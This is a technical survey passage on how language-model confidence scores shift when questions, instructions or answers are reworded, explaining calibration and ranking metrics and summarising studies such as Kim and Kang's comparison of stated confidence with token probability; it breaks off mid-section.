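# How much language model confidence changes when a question is reworded

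## Confidence scores and how their response to rewording is measured

Given any text, a large language model computes a probability for each token (word piece) that could come next. It writes by choosing one token after another using those probabilities. Its answers to factual questions are fluent whether or not they are right, so researchers attach a confidence score to an answer, a number from 0 to 1 meant to express how likely the answer is to be correct. Software can then show high-scoring answers directly and send low-scoring ones to a person for checking.

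Whether an answer is correct does not depend on how the question is phrased, so a confidence score should not depend on it either. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who is certain that Paris is a city in France and so will not doubt that Paris is a French city. In practice, scores do change with the wording. The size of the change depends on the kind of score, which part of the text was reworded and, to an awkward degree, how the experimenter measured the change.

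### Five kinds of score

Suppose a model receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and answers "Canberra". (All the scores in this example are invented.)

Token probability is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Suppose "Canberra" consists of two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.80 and the second, given the first, 0.98. The sequence likelihood is their product, 0.784. Products shrink as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 0.784, or 0.89. Both scores apply only to the exact wording of an answer, so "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" have different token probabilities even though they are the same answer. Mahaut and colleagues stress this limitation.

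P(True) needs a second prompt, which contains the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "True" (or "Yes"), such as 0.91. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked, such as 0.95. It can be used even with commercial models whose providers hide the token probabilities. Authors do not always distinguish the two. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), a study done without access to token probabilities, uses the name P(True) for a number the model reports in a second call. By the definitions here, that number is a stated confidence.

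To measure sampled confidence, the experimenter asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If eight answers out of ten are Canberra and two are Sydney, the sampled confidence in Canberra is 0.8. A model can repeat the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer on four of the nine questions DeepSeek got wrong and two of the eight Sonnet got wrong.

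A trained probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations and outputs a probability of truth or correctness, such as 0.88. Mahaut and colleagues trained a three-layer network on activations from the 24th layer of each model, using 54,000 statements, half of them true. A probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's weights, which rules it out for most commercial models.

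Now somebody rewords the question, and the model again answers "Canberra":

| Score | "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Which city is Australia's capital?" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability (geometric mean) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sampled confidence (10 answers) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Trained probe | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The five scores move by five different amounts. Any claim about how much "the model's confidence" changes has to name the score.

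### Question, instruction or answer

A measurement of how confidence responds to rewording also has to specify what was reworded, such as the question or the instruction. Mahaut and colleagues generated ten paraphrases of each question or statement. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses 30 paraphrases of each question and, separately, four wordings of the instruction.

The instruction is the text around the question, such as "give only the answer" or "state the probability that your answer is correct". In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) reworded only the instruction, because a reworded question can easily become ambiguous. Meyer and colleagues kept the question and the answer the same and reworded only the request for a confidence score.

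Finally, confidence can change with the wording of the answer being scored. Kim and Kang gave five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two correct forms of the same answer to a trivia question and collected a stated confidence for each, keeping the question and instruction the same. Stated confidence averaged 0.114 higher for the dataset's reference form than for the first alternative form on its list.

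A model may give a different answer when the question is reworded, which makes its confidence scores harder to compare. If the second wording yields "Sydney" with a score of 0.6, comparing that with 0.89 for "Canberra" mixes a change in confidence with a change of answer. Meyer and colleagues, like Kim and Kang, avoid this by fixing the answer, while Xia and colleagues compare only wordings that led to equivalent answers. Both methods leave out the cases in which rewording changed the model's answer, which are presumably the ones where it mattered most.

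### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if confidence agrees with accuracy: of the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct. A calibration curve plots accuracy against confidence, and a perfectly calibrated score lies on the diagonal. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts $n$ answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the distance between accuracy and mean confidence:

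$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Take 100 answers. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85; forty have a mean confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

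with $y_i$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

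An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score does not change it but may make the ECE much worse. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also measures ranking, but its chance level equals the share of correct answers. In the question-answering experiments of Mahaut and colleagues, that share ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 depending on the model, so an AUPRC of 0.25 could be no better than chance.

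A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty and gave every answer a confidence of 0.5, which was the average accuracy. The ECE was zero, but the Brier score was 0.25 and the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

All of these metrics use one score per answer, under one wording, and confidence can change a lot between wordings even when calibration is perfect under each. For example, a model might give the same answers to 400 questions under wordings A and B. For 100 questions, confidence is 0.9 under both wordings, and all 100 answers are correct. For another 100, it is 0.7 under both, and 60 are correct. Of the remaining 200, half get 0.9 under A and 0.7 under B, and the other half get the reverse, with 80 correct answers in each half. Under each wording,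 180 of the 200 answers at 0.9 are correct, as are 140 of the 200 at 0.7. The ECE is therefore zero under both wordings, even though confidence changed by 0.2 on half the questions.

### Measures of movement

Movement therefore needs measures of its own. The commonest is the spread, the standard deviation of the scores $c_1, \dots, c_M$ that one question receives under $M$ wordings:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

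Papers usually measure the spread in a model's confidence across rewordings of each question, then average it over questions. Xia and colleagues subtract that average from 1 to get a robustness metric, and also use metrics for stability and sensitivity to changes in the answer. Averaging hides differences between questions. An average spread of 0.05 could come from a model whose score varies by 0.05 on every question, or from one whose score stays the same on nine questions out of ten and jumps between 0 and 1 on the tenth.

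The largest gap is the highest score minus the lowest. It has a plain reading, namely how far apart two users could end up who ask the same thing in different words. But it can only grow as the experimenter adds wordings, so gaps from studies with 4 and with 30 wordings are not comparable as they stand. With just two wordings the gap is simply the absolute change. Meyer and colleagues report its average for their fixed answers, comparing the original confidence request with a paraphrase of it and with a version that asked for the probability of being wrong:

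| Model | Reworded request | Mean absolute change | Answers crossing 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed scale | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed scale | 0.066 | 6.1% |

The last column gives the share of answers that a cut-off rule, such as "show the answer if confidence is at least 0.8", would treat differently after the rewording. With 99 questions, 4.0% is four answers.

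Correlation instead measures whether the items that score high under one wording also score high under the other. It ignores the overall level of the scores, so if wording B lowers every score by 0.1, the correlation is still 1. Something similar happens with translations. Mahaut and colleagues report rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 across English, French and Polish for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon models, but a statistical test on the same scores rejected the hypothesis that the three languages share one distribution. The test shows that the distributions differ, but not by how much. Correlation can also make small changes look large. When nearly all scores are between 0.94 and 0.96, shifts of 0.01 are enough to eliminate it.

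The rate of changed answers is the share of questions on which a rewording produces a different answer. It does not capture changes in confidence when the answer stays the same, as when a model keeps answering "Canberra" but its confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.55. Another measure, used for probability forecasts, expresses inconsistency as the profit a gambler could make from it.

### Converting between gap and spread

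Some studies report spreads and others report gaps, but one can be roughly converted to the other. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the expected largest gap is the spread times a number that depends only on how many wordings are used. The middle column below gives that number for the underlying spread, the value one would find with a very large number of wordings. A spread calculated from the same few wordings with the formula above is smaller on average, and the right-hand column allows for that.

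| Wordings | Expected gap, in spreads of the underlying scatter | Expected gap, in spreads from the same wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

So a reported spread of 0.05 over ten wordings suggests a largest gap of roughly 0.17 on a typical question.

The conversion between spread and largest gap fails for scores near 0 or 1. A score that averages 0.97 has almost no room above it, so its scatter is lopsided, and some scores jump from one end of the scale to the other. Xia and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters correctly named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs under ten wordings of the instruction, but its P(True) was 1.00 for five wordings and 0.00 for the other five. The spread is 0.5 and the gap is 1, which is 2 spreads instead of 3.3. (Stated confidence for the same answer was 0.95 all ten times.) Xia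 and colleagues prove that the largest gap is always at least 2 spreads, whatever the shape of the scatter. It is also at most $\sqrt{2M}$ spreads for $M$ wordings, or about 4.5 for ten wordings.

### Two controls

A confidence score can vary even when the model receives exactly the same text again. The repeat baseline is the size of this variation, and only changes beyond it count as an effect of wording.

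Token probabilities vary slightly when the same prompt is repeated, because graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on what else they are processing, and the order affects rounding. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this variation in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters by submitting the same prompts alongside varying other prompts. The variation was significant for token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A single baseline for all questions will therefore be too high for confident answers and too low for doubtful ones. The generated text also varies, even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that on exact repeats gpt-4o-mini produced different output about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b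 less than a tenth, though different output can still contain the same answer.

Sampled confidence has by far the largest baseline, purely because of sampling error. If a model answers "Canberra" with a true frequency of 0.8, the shares in two separate batches of ten answers will differ by about 0.14 on average. The fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in the invented table above could therefore easily be due to chance.

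If repeat variation and wording variation are independent, the squares of their spreads add up to the square of the total spread. A total spread of 0.10 with a repeat spread of 0.06 therefore leaves $\sqrt{0.10^2 - 0.06^2} = 0.08$ for the wording. Few experiments allow this subtraction. Meyer and colleagues report no repeat baseline, and they could not set the temperature on the service they used to run Claude Sonnet 5, so some unknown part of that model's figures of 0.053 and 0.066 may be repeat variation. Kim and Kang come closer to a baseline. They gave each model its own earlier answer, had it write only the probability, and found that mean stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination of model and dataset.

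The other control is a check that the rewording kept the meaning. Researchers often have a language model write the paraphrases, and some turn out narrower, broader or simply wrong. The standard automatic filter tests for entailment in both directions, using a separate model to judge whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. Both directions are needed because a paraphrase can follow from the original and still claim less. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" implies "Canberra is a city in Australia", but the reverse fails, and a model could reasonably have more confidence in the weaker claim. Mahaut and colleagues applied this filter to their ten paraphrases per item, removed repetitions, and kept about eight. Questions are harder to filter than statements because entailment holds only between sentences that can be true or false.

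Filters make mistakes too, so researchers also have people review the results. Mahaut and colleagues read 100 of their translations and found almost no errors. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which answers meant the same, then had two people check a sample of 200 of its groupings. One approved 97.5% and the other 96.5%. Even a faithful paraphrase can be more ambiguous than the original or use rarer words, and neither check will catch that reliably. Some of the effects that researchers attribute to wording may therefore be reasonable responses to a question that has become harder to read.

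### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Other researchers locate the trouble in how experimenters mark the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, among them GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with twelve differently worded templates. Under the usual automatic marking, the accuracy of Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ran from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each response matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Much of the apparent sensitivity had come from correct responses in a form that the marking rule did not accept. (The paper also gives the remaining range as 0.17. Twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.005 cannot span more than about 0.025, so 0.017 is the likelier figure.)

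The finding is convincing for average accuracy but weaker for individual questions. Human annotators marked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark, and on 27% of the questions correctness still changed between at least two of the twelve templates. On the hardest science benchmark, the figure was 48%. Confidence scores apply to individual answers, which can switch between right and wrong without changing the average because the switches can cancel out.

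Hua and colleagues did not measure confidence, and their objection applies to some confidence scores more than others. Spread, gap and correlation use no correctness labels, so bad marking cannot produce them. Kim and Kang fixed both the answer and its label, and the token probability still moved when the surrounding text changed. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the automatic marking that Hua and colleagues criticise compares the token probabilities of the options. The instability of those probabilities under rewording is a nuisance to remove when measuring accuracy, but it is the finding when token probability is used as a confidence score.

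Calibration is more sensitive to grading errors because it depends on correctness labels. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that exact matching had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. Correcting these labels and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 and Sonnet's from 0.88 to 0.919. A correct, high-confidence answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. If one wording produces more answers in an unusual form than another, the ECE will differ between the two wordings even if confidence doesn't change. Kim and Kang's results suggest that ranking is less affected. They compared stated confidence with token probability after a bare question, and switching to exact matching changed the difference in ECE between the two by 0.181 and the difference in AUROC by 0.033.

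The artefact can affect the sampled confidence score itself, because calculating the score requires deciding which answers agree. Exact matching in Meyer and colleagues' data treated "Dolenz, The Monkees" and "Mickey Dolenz (The Monkees)" as different answers. A rewording that only makes a model alternate between two such forms would lower its sampled confidence, even though the model named the same man every time.

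## Token probability of the same answer in different surrounding text

Replacing one word of an answer can greatly change its token probability. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), a short passage says that Addison practised for months before taking a driving test, and the model has to say whether Addison is excited, careless or devoted. The model assigned the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. Replacing that word with "dedicated" raised the probability to 0.94, while "dedication" got 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11.

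These four figures can't all be plain token probabilities, because they add up to 1.48 and the probabilities of different complete answers to one prompt can't total more than 1. Jiang and colleagues normally divide an answer's probability by the total for all the options, and may have done so here for each wording separately. The example therefore shows that wording matters a great deal, but not how much the raw probability changed.

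### Competition between synonymous answers

A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings it could write. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives 0.50 to "Canberra", 0.25 to "It's Canberra", 0.20 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.05 to everything else. The first three answers name the same city and have a combined probability of 0.95, but the most likely one has a probability of only 0.50. Another model that always replies in one word might give "Canberra" 0.95 even if it has no more information about Australia.

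*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the effect. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." a lower one. The paper corrects for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a stock phrase such as "the answer is:", so that rare wordings are not penalized for being rare. This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. But the resulting ratio can exceed 1, so it cannot be used directly as a confidence score.

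For multiple-choice questions, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much probability synonyms could be taking. Let $P(\ell)$ be the probability of a listed option and $P(G_\ell)$ the total for all strings with the same meaning. Then

$$\sum_{\ell}\bigl(P(G_\ell) - P(\ell)\bigr) \le 1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell)$$

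because synonyms can only hold probability that the listed options do not. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise the bath to 0.65 at most, or the puddle to 0.45, and the model's choice stands either way.

Listing the options in the prompt leaves little room for other wordings to compete with them for probability. In tests with GPT-3 and other models of that period, listing them raised their combined probability from about 0 to 67% on average, while the question itself added only 3 points. With instruction-tuned models and two worked examples in the prompt, competition could have changed the model's choice on no more than 5% of questions. An open question has no such list to limit competition.

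Jiang and colleagues tried to recover the lost probability by pooling paraphrases of each answer option. They translated each option into German and back, taking ten versions in each direction. They kept the five most frequent paraphrases, added up their probabilities and normalised the totals over the options. With a 3-billion-parameter question-answering model already fine-tuned for calibration, pooling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.057 to 0.051 on one group of multiple-choice tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder test. With 11 billion parameters, the ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.035 on the first group and fell from 0.107 to 0.092 on the harder test. Using more than ten paraphrases brought little further gain.

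These improvements are modest. Temperature scaling, which divides all the log probabilities by one constant, took the smaller model from 0.144 to 0.075 on the harder test. Scores too close to 0 or 1 seem to have been a bigger problem there than unlucky wording.

A newer form of pooling uses sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had models answer each question many times and used another model to reduce the responses to short answers. They measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer, which this report calls a sampled confidence. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, this score was well calibrated whether the prompt asked for a single word or a full sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in either style.

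Pooling accounts for differences in how an answer is worded, but *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the general point that pooled probabilities may still depend on the prompt, because the probabilities that go into them do.

### One answer in several contexts

Kim and Kang held the answer fixed and measured the effect of changing the prompt. They tested five open instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B (with its reasoning mode off) and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from four datasets covering trivia, school science, common misconceptions and academic subjects. This gave 20 model-dataset pairs, each with 734 to 1,155 questions.

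1. A prompt asks for a short best guess and the probability that it is correct. The model writes, say, "Canberra" after the marker "Guess:" and 0.95 after "Probability:", always choosing the likeliest token. This fixes the answer and its stated confidence.
2. A matching rule compares "Canberra" with the dataset's accepted answers. This fixes the correctness label.
3. The experimenters insert "Canberra" after some other text and read the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The model writes nothing new. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities.
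4. They calculate the ECE and AUROC of the stated confidence and of the token probability. The difference between the two is the gap.
5. They change the text in front of "Canberra" and repeat steps 3 and 4 to see how far the gap shifts.

The main comparison uses two contexts. The "bare question" is the question and the word "Answer:", with the answer at the start of the model's reply. The "generating prompt" is the text from step 1 up to and including "Guess:", after which the model originally produced the answer. Xia and colleagues also scored one answer under several instructions, but those instructions did not differ in whether they asked for confidence.

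| Over 20 settings | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the gap after the bare question | 0.304 | 0.145 |
| Average size of the shift to the generating prompt | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Settings where the shift is clear of zero | 19 | 17 |
| Settings where the better score changes | 8 | 8 |

"Clear of zero" means that the 95% interval, which Kim and Kang obtained by resampling the answers, excludes zero. The last row includes only settings in which the gap itself is clear of zero in both contexts. In those settings, two researchers using the same model, answers and labels could correctly report opposite results about whether stated confidence or token probability is better. Including reversals within the margin of error raises the number for AUROC to 13.

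Stated confidence and correctness never change, so the whole shift comes from the token probability. Its average rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 in the generating prompt. Variation between repeated runs is far too small to explain this rise, since scores for identical strings differed by at most 0.010 between batches.

### Rescaling and re-ranking

Averaged over the settings, the ECE of token probability is nearly the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308), but it changes a lot in individual settings, rising in some and falling in others. Token probability is lower than accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings when the answer follows the bare question, and higher than accuracy in all 20 when the answer is in the generating prompt.

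Whether the bare question or the generating prompt gives the lower ECE therefore depends largely on how hard the questions are, because the ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If a model has exactly the average scores above and an accuracy of 0.7 on an easy dataset, its ECE is at least 0.55 after the bare question and at least 0.03 in the generating prompt. If its accuracy is 0.3 on a hard dataset, the lower limits are 0.15 and 0.43. The experiments showed the same pattern, with the generating prompt giving the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 0.5 and in none with accuracy below 0.5.

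A change of scale like this would be fairly harmless because recalibrating the scores could correct it. But AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, also changes. If a correct answer has a token probability of 0.10 after the bare question and a wrong answer has 0.20, multiplying both by four would still leave the wrong answer with the higher score. AUROC rises only if correct answers move above wrong ones, for example if the correct answer rises to 0.85 and the wrong one to 0.70.

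That happened in all 20 settings. The average AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 after the bare question, not much better than chance, to 0.757 in the generating prompt. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, between the two.

Kim and Kang checked this with isotonic regression, which removes differences of scale by fitting the best non-decreasing curve from score to accuracy. Even with a separate curve for each context, the Brier score was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 in the generating prompt. The curves also did not transfer between contexts. Applying the generating prompt's curve to scores from the bare question raised the Brier score by 0.124, and the reverse raised it by 0.149.

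### The instruction matters more than the position

The generating prompt differs from the bare question in several ways. To separate their effects, Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time and scored the same answers after each addition. The model's reply began with either "Answer:" or "Guess:". The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| User's message | Token probability after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Answer:" | Token probability after "Guess:" | AUROC after "Guess:" |
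|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.612 | 0.709 | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Most of the change comes with the instruction to give a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply shifted the ECE gap by only 0.031 on average, compared with 0.175 for that instruction. When the reply opens with "Guess:", asking for a probability raises the scores but hardly affects the ranking. Kim and Kang do not assign a percentage of the shift to each part because the size of each step depends on the order in which the parts are added.

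A likely explanation is that the model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer, although the experiment doesn't test this. A chat model that receives only a question may well begin "The capital of Australia is", which leaves little probability for a reply that begins "Canberra". An instruction to be brief removes many of those alternatives. If the share of probability that goes to full sentences varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, that would also explain why token probability ranks answers so badly after the bare question.

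The multiple-choice results are consistent with this. When the models saw the options and replied with a letter, the AUROC shift averaged only 0.043, and the better score never changed under that metric. But the simpler prompt in this experiment already asked for a letter and nothing else, so the two contexts were more alike to begin with. (Listing options also makes scores sensitive to the order of the options.)

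### Generated answers, baselines and larger models

The main comparison favors the prompt that generated the answer. The model chose the most likely token at each step, so its answer almost has to score well under that prompt.

Kim and Kang tested whether an answer scores higher in the prompt that produced it by collecting a second set of answers, using the short-guess instruction without any request for confidence. On questions where the two answers differed, the one from the confidence prompt scored 0.318 higher in the confidence prompt and 0.121 lower under the short-guess instruction. After the bare question, the two sets scored almost the same. When Kim and Kang repeated the main comparison with the second set, the average shift was 0.181 in ECE and 0.161 in AUROC. The shift was distinguishable from zero in 17 settings for ECE and 15 for AUROC. The original answers' advantage in their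 own prompt probably inflates the original result, but most of the effect remains with the second set.

The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. Going from the short-guess instruction to the generating prompt shifts the gap by 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and the better score does not clearly change in any setting. The headline figures of 0.287 and 0.189 are for going from no instruction to a detailed one. The shift is likely to be smaller between two prompts that both ask for a short answer.

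Larger models show no improvement. Kim and Kang repeated the main comparison on four of them (for the 72-billion-parameter model, with only 250 questions from three of the datasets):

| Model | Average shift in ECE gap | Average shift in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main five models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.306 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.354 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.359 | 0.295 |
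| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.337 | 0.288 |

The shift was clearly different from zero for every larger model on every dataset, under both metrics. It was smaller in the base versions of the original five models, at 0.140 in ECE and 0.137 in AUROC, and token probability ranked answers better when measured in the generating prompt in only 9 of 20 settings. Instruction tuning may therefore make token probability more dependent on instructions, but the comparison is rough because base models often ignored the requested format, which left only 16% of the questions for Llama and 12% for Ministral. The experiments include no closed commercial models or models that reason before answering.

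### Rewording a supplied answer

Kim and Kang also changed the answer while keeping the prompt the same. On questions that the model had answered correctly, its own answer had an average token probability of 0.833 in the prompt that had generated it, while the dataset's reference answer averaged 0.460 in the same prompt. Both answers are correct, and on some questions they are the same string, so the difference comes from the questions where the wording differs. Much newer models thus have the same weakness as the one that gave "dedicated" a higher probability than "devoted".

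Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded, even though a model that reads an answer and writes a number could respond to its meaning. The rise of 0.114 from the first alternative form of a trivia answer to the reference form, mentioned in the previous section, came entirely from questions where the two strings differed, and on those questions the rise was 0.152. Across all the trivia questions, it ranged from 0.030 for Llama-3-8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the newer models. The reference form may get higher confidence because it is more familiar to the model. It matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the first alternative.

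An effect of 0.114 is about twice the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Across all four datasets, the reference answer received 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer, which Kim and Kang took from another model's mistakes on the same question. In 46% of pairs the two got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. On the trivia questions, the correct answer received 0.074 more confidence than the wrong answer when written in its reference form, but 0.019 less when written as the first alternative. Obviously unsuitable answers, taken from unrelated questions, averaged 0.183, so the models were not writing high numbers for every answer.

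A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence. According to Kim and Kang's summary, chat models are more confident when the answer appears as their own. Kim and Kang's experiment did not attribute the supplied answers to anyone, but models still gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

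### A reporting checklist

Kim and Kang propose that any comparison of stated confidence with token probability should report:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer
- that the token probability and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer, rather than to the reference answer
- the full text in front of the answer when the experimenter reads its token probability, including the chat template, and where the answer starts
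- how the token probabilities are combined
- the rule for marking answers correct, and the answer format
- a ranking metric such as AUROC beside the ECE, and how the ECE was estimated
- intervals for the gap, with a claim that one score is better only where they exclude zero
- the source and exact wording of any supplied answer.

Changing the context moved the ECE gap by 0.287. Using only the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean moved it by only 0.054 after the bare question, and using different ways of estimating the ECE moved it by at most 0.027.

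Published studies often omit details of how they obtained the probability-based score. Kim and Kang examined twelve earlier studies containing fifteen comparisons of the two kinds of score. Eleven comparisons stated the context in which the probability-based score was obtained. Five of those used a prompt that asked for confidence, and six used one that did not. Seven of the fifteen comparisons came with code. One person did the rating, and the selection was not systematic, so the figures show that practices differ but not how common each one is.

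Any surrounding text affects an answer's token probability, and Kim and Kang recommend measuring it in the context where the score will be used. Software that decides whether to show a model's own answer should use the token probability from the prompt that generated the answer, and should set its threshold using that prompt too. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the average answer after the bare question (0.149) but accept the same answer in the generating prompt (0.732). If the answer comes from another model or a database, its token probability will tend to be lower, and the threshold must be set using answers from the same source.

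## Confidence in a fact stated in different ways

Token probability necessarily changes with an answer's wording, but a score for the truth of a whole statement could in principle stay the same. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell proposed a type of trained probe that reads such a score from a model's internal activations, and they argued that it would depend less on how a claim is phrased. When Mahaut and colleagues tested this kind of probe on reworded statements, the scores for many individual facts still depended heavily on the phrasing.

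### The statements and their paraphrases

Mahaut and colleagues used Wikipedia facts stored as triplets, such as "Victor Hugo", "was born in" and "France". They turned each triplet into a true statement, then made a false one by replacing the object with a random one from the same relation ("Victor Hugo was born in China"), so that the sentence stayed grammatical. They kept 6,800 true and 6,800 false statements for testing. The eight models were Falcon (7 and 40 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Mixtral (46.7 billion), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

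The tuned Mixtral also wrote the ten paraphrases of each statement. Under its prompt, it could change the words and sentence structure but not add or omit details. For "Michie Mee is a [sic] actress by profession", it wrote "Acting is the profession of Michie Mee", but also "Michie Mee is an artist who acts for a living", which adds a detail. The two-way entailment filter, which is meant to catch such additions, left about eight paraphrases per statement.

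Mahaut and colleagues trained one probe for each model on the original English statements and did not retrain it for the paraphrases. A probe involves no sampling, so it gives the same score for the same text, apart from rounding. Variation between repeated runs can therefore explain very little of the results below.

### Stable rankings, unstable facts

The first test measured how well each method ranks true statements above false ones. Mahaut and colleagues made ten sets, each containing one randomly chosen paraphrase of every statement, and computed AUPRC on each set. AUPRC varied by 5 to 10 percentage points across the sets. The largest standard deviation was 3 points, for a probe that predicts from a question alone whether the model will answer it correctly. These figures are consistent, since ten values with a standard deviation of 3 points typically span about 10 points. Mahaut and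 colleagues conclude that all the methods are robust to paraphrasing.

This result means little for scores taken from a question alone. On their conference poster, Mahaut and colleagues describe every method except the trained probe as barely above chance at predicting whether the model will answer correctly, so rewording the question could not make those predictions much worse. The result means more for the true and false statements, where all the methods did better than chance and the stated confidence of the tuned Mistral 7B was competitive with the probe.

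The second test measured how much the probe's score varied across paraphrases of each fact. Many facts had almost no spread, but many others had a large one, up to 0.5, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1. With eight wordings, a spread that high means that the probe scored about half of them near 0 and the other half near 1. Mahaut and colleagues plot the distribution but give no average, so how common such reversals are is unclear. According to the poster, the popularity of the object and the type of relation explain the reversals only weakly.

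AUPRC can stay stable despite a spread of 0.5 because each paraphrase set contains a similar share of wordings that lower the probe's score. Suppose one wording in ten drops the score for a true statement from 0.95 to 0.05. In a random set, about 680 of the 6,800 true statements will have such a wording, with a standard deviation of only 25. The share of lowered scores will therefore be close to 10% in every set, and AUPRC will hardly change. The affected statements differ from set to set, but AUPRC does not depend on which ones they are. Like AUROC, it also stays the same when scores change but their order does not.

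Someone who screens thousands of statements will therefore see steady performance, but when a person checks a single fact, the result can fall anywhere in the range that different wordings produce.

### A spread of 0.7

A very few facts in the same plot have a spread of 0.7, which the usual formula does not allow. One explanation is a variant of the standard deviation that divides by $M-1$ instead of $M$, the number of wordings. Its maximum depends on how many wordings there are:

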